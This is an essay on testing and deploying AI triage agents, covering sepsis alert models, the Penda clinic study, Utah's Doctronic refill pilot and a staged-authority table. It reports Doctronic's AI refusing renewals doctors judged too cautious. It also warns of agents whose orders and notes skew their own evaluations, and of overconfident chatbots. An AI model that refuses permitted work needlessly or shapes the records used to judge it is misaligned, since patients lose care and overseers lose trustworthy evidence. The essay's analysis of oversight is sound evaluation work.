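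A written case also gives the model all the information at once, while a triage nurse gets it one answer at a time. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, stopped nurse–patient conversations at five points and asked six language models how urgent the case was. The models picked up relevant details from the later turns, yet they gave the correct urgency level a lower probability as the conversation went on. They also tended to choose middle levels, as ChatGPT Health did. A language model wrote 425 of the 475 conversations, so somebody should repeat the test with real ones. If real conversations give the same result, it matters a great deal for agents, because they would be conducting the conversation.

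### Tests on past records

Srirag and colleagues note that in earlier tests, which used completed patient records, language models performed at close to the level of physicians. A completed record contains what the nurse thought to ask and the doctor thought to measure, so clinicians have already done some of the hard work. The sepsis models had a similar advantage when testers included scores calculated after a doctor had acted.

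Researchers have found a related flaw in models that recommend treatment for sepsis. Developers usually build these with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from past patients which actions tend to lead to good outcomes. Tan, Chan and colleagues trained one such model on 25,370 intensive care stays (*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, 2026). For each four-hour block of a stay, the model chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure.

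Blocks like these can put cause and effect in the wrong order. Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo call this flaw temporal misalignment and study its effects in *Off by a beat* (2026), which *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites.

Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 at 08:00, which is dangerously low. At 09:00 a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure rises to 75 and stays there until noon. The average for the block from 08:00 to noon is 70, an acceptable value. If the developer pairs that average with the drug given in the same block, the model learns that doctors start vasopressors at a pressure of 70, when this doctor acted on a reading of 55. Pairing the drug with the previous block's readings would ensure that the readings came before the decision, but they may be hours old.

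Tests on the same records can miss this kind of mistake because the test data have the same blocks. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that forcing irregular decisions into a fixed schedule makes models fragile in a way that standard retrospective tests can't detect. A 2026 conference paper in the November program of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) makes a related criticism of models for treating sepsis in intensive care, arguing that the standard metrics measure only how closely a model imitates past behavior.

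A general language model that nobody trained on such blocks wouldn't inherit the timing flaw. But *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a more fundamental limit on testing treatment decisions with old records. The records contain only the result of the treatment the doctor chose, not the result of the one an agent would have chosen. The review concludes that clinicians should stay in the loop, which seems right for treatment until someone has prospective results.

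### Would a general model vary between hospitals?

The case for caution is weakest on whether a model will carry over from one hospital to another. Version 2 of Epic's model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, partly because each had refitted it to its own patients. A language model has the same weights everywhere and can cope with two hospitals using different words for the same thing, so it may well carry over better than a formula fitted to one hospital's laboratory values. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have published a live test of one language-model triage agent at several hospitals.

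Some differences between hospitals would remain whichever model they used. Sepsis was about three times as common at Oregon Health & Science University as at MetroHealth in the study by Wong and colleagues, and blood counts come back faster in some hospitals than in others. An agent that requests a lactate test also needs someone free to draw the blood.

Hospitals may also differ in how many needless referrals they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. Yamin and colleagues point out that a crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic could reasonably choose differently. Without instructions, the models they tested made very different trade-offs, which sometimes shifted with the reasoning setting. When given a trade-off to follow, GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed it closely, Claude models moved in the right direction but less than asked, and some smaller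 configurations barely moved. A hospital therefore can't assume that an agent will follow the trade-off in its instructions, and has to measure the agent's actual threshold.

### From a score to an action

At the threshold that caught 60% of cases at Michigan, version 2 had a PPV of 13%. Out of 100 alerts, 87 would send staff to check patients who didn't have sepsis. An agent that treated on the same signal would treat those 87 patients for sepsis. A few of them would have another infection and need antibiotics anyway, but the rest would risk an allergic reaction or a *C. difficile* infection without benefit.

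A capable agent would check more than the score before treating. It could read the notes, see that the patient had surgery yesterday and ask the nurse how he looks. If it dismissed 80% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones, it would treat about 12 patients with sepsis and 17 without. That would be much better than relying on the score alone, but most of the patients it treated still wouldn't have sepsis.

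An agent that orders tests and treatment also changes the data used to evaluate it. Sepsis-3 counts only patients who have had a culture and antibiotics. Some of the 87 patients without sepsis might have organ dysfunction from heart failure or dehydration, and no doctor would have suspected an infection. If there are 30 such patients and the agent orders a culture and antibiotics for everyone it flags, those 30 now meet the definition. The agent's measured PPV rises from 13% to 43%, even though it flagged the same people.

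Alerts can have this effect too, but only when a doctor agrees to place the orders. An agent removes that check. It may also write the notes, so doctors who review the charts later would read the agent's own account of why the patient looked septic.

Yang and colleagues suggest a way to get a more independent answer. Reviewers see only the information available at a given hour, such as six in the morning on the third day after an operation. They don't know what the model predicted or what happened next, and the cases include patients who did well. If an agent were triaging patients, the hospital would also have to remove the agent's notes and orders from the chart before the review. That becomes harder as the agent does more of the work, which is a good reason to build the set of reviewed cases before the agent starts.

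### What happened in live use

The best live evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o and others didn't. The tool read the clinician's notes at each stage of the visit, but the clinician made every decision. The tool showed green if it found no problem, yellow for advice the clinician could ignore, and red for a serious concern that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

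Independent physicians who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The physicians judged errors from the written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the drop may reflect better documentation rather than better care. Staff from Penda and OpenAI ran the study, and both had an interest in a good result.

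The team also had language models grade the visits. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 22% drop in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. If Korom and colleagues had relied on GPT-4.1, the cheaper grader, they would have overstated the benefit by about two-thirds without any dishonesty. Developers can increasingly use language models as graders, which creates a new way for an evaluation to measure the wrong thing.

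As with the sepsis alerts, the results depended heavily on how staff used the tool. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice from an earlier version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The later version ran automatically, and its effect grew once Penda began encouraging staff to use it. This is good evidence for using AI as an adviser, but almost no evidence about AI that acts alone.

Utah is testing something closer to that. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions there. Like triage, this requires the system to decide which patients can safely go without seeing a doctor. Utah waived the rules that would have blocked it, and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

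The company's own July 2025 study helped persuade the state. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care telehealth cases and chose a treatment plan in line with theirs in 99%. The developer tested the AI on a different task and scored it by its agreement with clinicians. This resembles how Epic measured its first sepsis model.

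The pilot itself is more careful. The system covers 191 common drugs and can't start a new treatment or renew a controlled drug. According to Fortune (2026), doctors check the first 250 renewals in each medication category before the AI can handle that category alone, and then 10% of later ones. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes checks on 250 patients in real time and on the next 1,000 afterwards.

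Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when doctors still checked everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with the AI 91% of the time. Counting a second doctor's opinion raised agreement to 97%. That figure is generous because the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could only raise the agreement rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

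After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident, but the state had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. By October, three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) had pilots in the state, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

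Checking 250 renewals is enough to catch a common error but not a rare one. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, a standard approximation for 95% confidence), or 240 in 20,000 renewals. The later 10% sample would reveal rare errors only slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 20,000 renewals would include about 20 dangerous ones, and the doctors would see about two of them.

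### Compared with what?

People who want to move faster have a strong point when they say that human triage is flawed too. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and two language models with physicians' assessments of about 1,500 children. Nurses chose the same urgency level as the physician for 53.1% of the children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. Agreement with a physician isn't the same as being right, but the nurses' result makes it hard to insist that an agent must be nearly perfect. Grok 3's lower score is also a reason not to assume that any language model will do.

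Other figures support this. In the first Michigan study, about a third of patients with sepsis got antibiotics late or not at all. At Penda, the tool avoided one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, a 13% reduction, so clinicians without it must have made errors in about 55% of visits.

Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test is live triage, where he thinks clinicians still do better. He may be right, but hardly anyone has measured it. A fair comparison would test an agent against the staff who would otherwise do the job, at the same hospital and on the same patients. A silent trial can do this if doctors review the nurses' decisions as well as the agent's.

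An equal error rate wouldn't make AI agents as safe as nurses. Different nurses make different mistakes, and a colleague often catches them. ChatGPT Health made the same mistake in 28 of 32 responses about asthma, and software with that fault would repeat the mistake at every hospital using it. Adding a second model as a check may help less than hoped, because Srirag and colleagues found that models agreed with each other more than with the correct answer.

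Today's models are far more capable than the penalized regression Epic released in 2018, which should make hospitals more willing to start testing them and more optimistic about the result. But much of what went wrong with Epic's model had little to do with its capability. Epic counted the wrong scores, and most customers never published a check of the model. Both could happen again with a much better model.

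The best argument against delaying deployment is that an AI agent could prevent errors in the meantime. If the Penda tool prevents treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year, as Korom and colleagues estimate, then each month without it leaves about 2,400 visits with errors it would have prevented. Whether a hospital should wait anyway depends mostly on how long a bad agent would go unnoticed.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that an agent would save two lives a month and a 30% chance that it would cause two extra deaths a month, and that a two-month silent trial would show which. Waiting for the trial would mean 2.8 fewer lives saved on average (0.7 × 2 × 2). Going ahead without it would cause an average of 0.6 extra deaths a month (0.3 × 2) until the hospital noticed the harm and stopped using the agent. The hospital should therefore go ahead if it would notice the harm within about four and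 a half months, and wait if noticing would take longer than five. The first Epic Sepsis Model was in use for about three years before anyone published an independent test.

These numbers are invented, and a silent trial measures accuracy rather than lives saved. But the calculation shows why the argument depends so much on errors being hidden. If triage mistakes were obvious within a week, hospitals could reasonably learn by deploying the agents.

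This history also shows that validation has to be much faster than it has been. The multi-hospital test of version 2 came out three and a half years after the model's release. By late July 2026, less than seven months after ChatGPT Health's launch, the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested was no longer available to the public. If validation takes years and versions last only months, a published study will nearly always describe a model that hospitals no longer use.

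A small hospital might need most of a year to collect enough sepsis cases for a reasonable test, and the vendor may replace the model before then. Hospitals can ask vendors to keep a version fixed until the test is done.

### How much authority, and for which actions?

A hospital doesn't have to choose between banning an agent and letting it run the emergency department. It can increase the agent's authority in steps. For suspected sepsis, they might look like this:

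| Authority | What the agent does | What the hospital can learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records its decisions where staff can't see them | How accurate it is before it affects the records | Patients get no benefit yet |
| Advice | Tells the nurse that it suspects sepsis, and why | Whether staff respond and treat patients sooner | Staff ignore it, or trust it too much |
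| Action with review | Prepares orders for cultures and antibiotics for a doctor to approve | How often doctors change the orders | Doctors approve without looking |
| Action alone, if reversible | Requests repeat vital signs or an earlier nurse visit | Whether care improves when nobody checks each decision | Needless requests take staff away from other patients |

Advice has the best evidence behind it, thanks to Penda. Action with review may be less safe than it sounds, because it depends on the reviewer catching the agent's mistakes. If an agent prepares 1,000 orders and 50 are wrong, a careful doctor who catches 40 of the 50 agrees with the agent 96% of the time, and 10 wrong orders reach patients. A tired doctor who catches only 10 agrees 99% of the time, and 40 wrong orders reach patients. A very high agreement rate can therefore mean that doctors are missing errors. The hospital can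 check by adding a few orders it knows are wrong, with a block that stops them from reaching patients, and counting how many the doctors catch.

Sending reviewers only the cases the agent is unsure about would save them time, but it would have missed all 23 responses in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) that underestimated an emergency. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23, and in 95.6% of responses overall. The probabilities that Yamin and colleagues collected were much more informative. It's probably better to ask a model how likely an emergency is than how sure it is of its answer, and to send some patients to a person whatever the model answers, such as anyone with very low blood pressure.

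It makes sense to let AI agents act alone first where a mistake does little harm. If an agent with a PPV of 13% asks for repeat vital signs on 100 patients, 87 of the requests are needless and, at five minutes each, take about seven hours of nursing time. That is a real burden, but no patient gets an unnecessary drug. Moving a patient up the queue is also easy to reverse, although everyone she passes waits longer. Moving a patient down the queue or sending her home is much harder to correct because staff may not see her get worse, so an agent should need far stronger evidence before it does either.

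The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes a similar approach to risk, comparing emergency, urgent and chronic care when it considers whether Doctronic's system should need access to patients' existing health records. Renewing a blood-pressure drug that someone has taken for years is a sensible place to start. The company's founders hope to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, but these would be a different kind of decision, so good results on renewals would be weak evidence for allowing them.

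An agent should also return to a lower level of authority when it changes. After Doctronic's doctors judged 31% of its AI's refusals too cautious, Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may be the right change, but it moves the approval threshold, and the doctors' earlier reviews cover only the system before the change. Doctors should again check every renewal until the tuned version has its own record.
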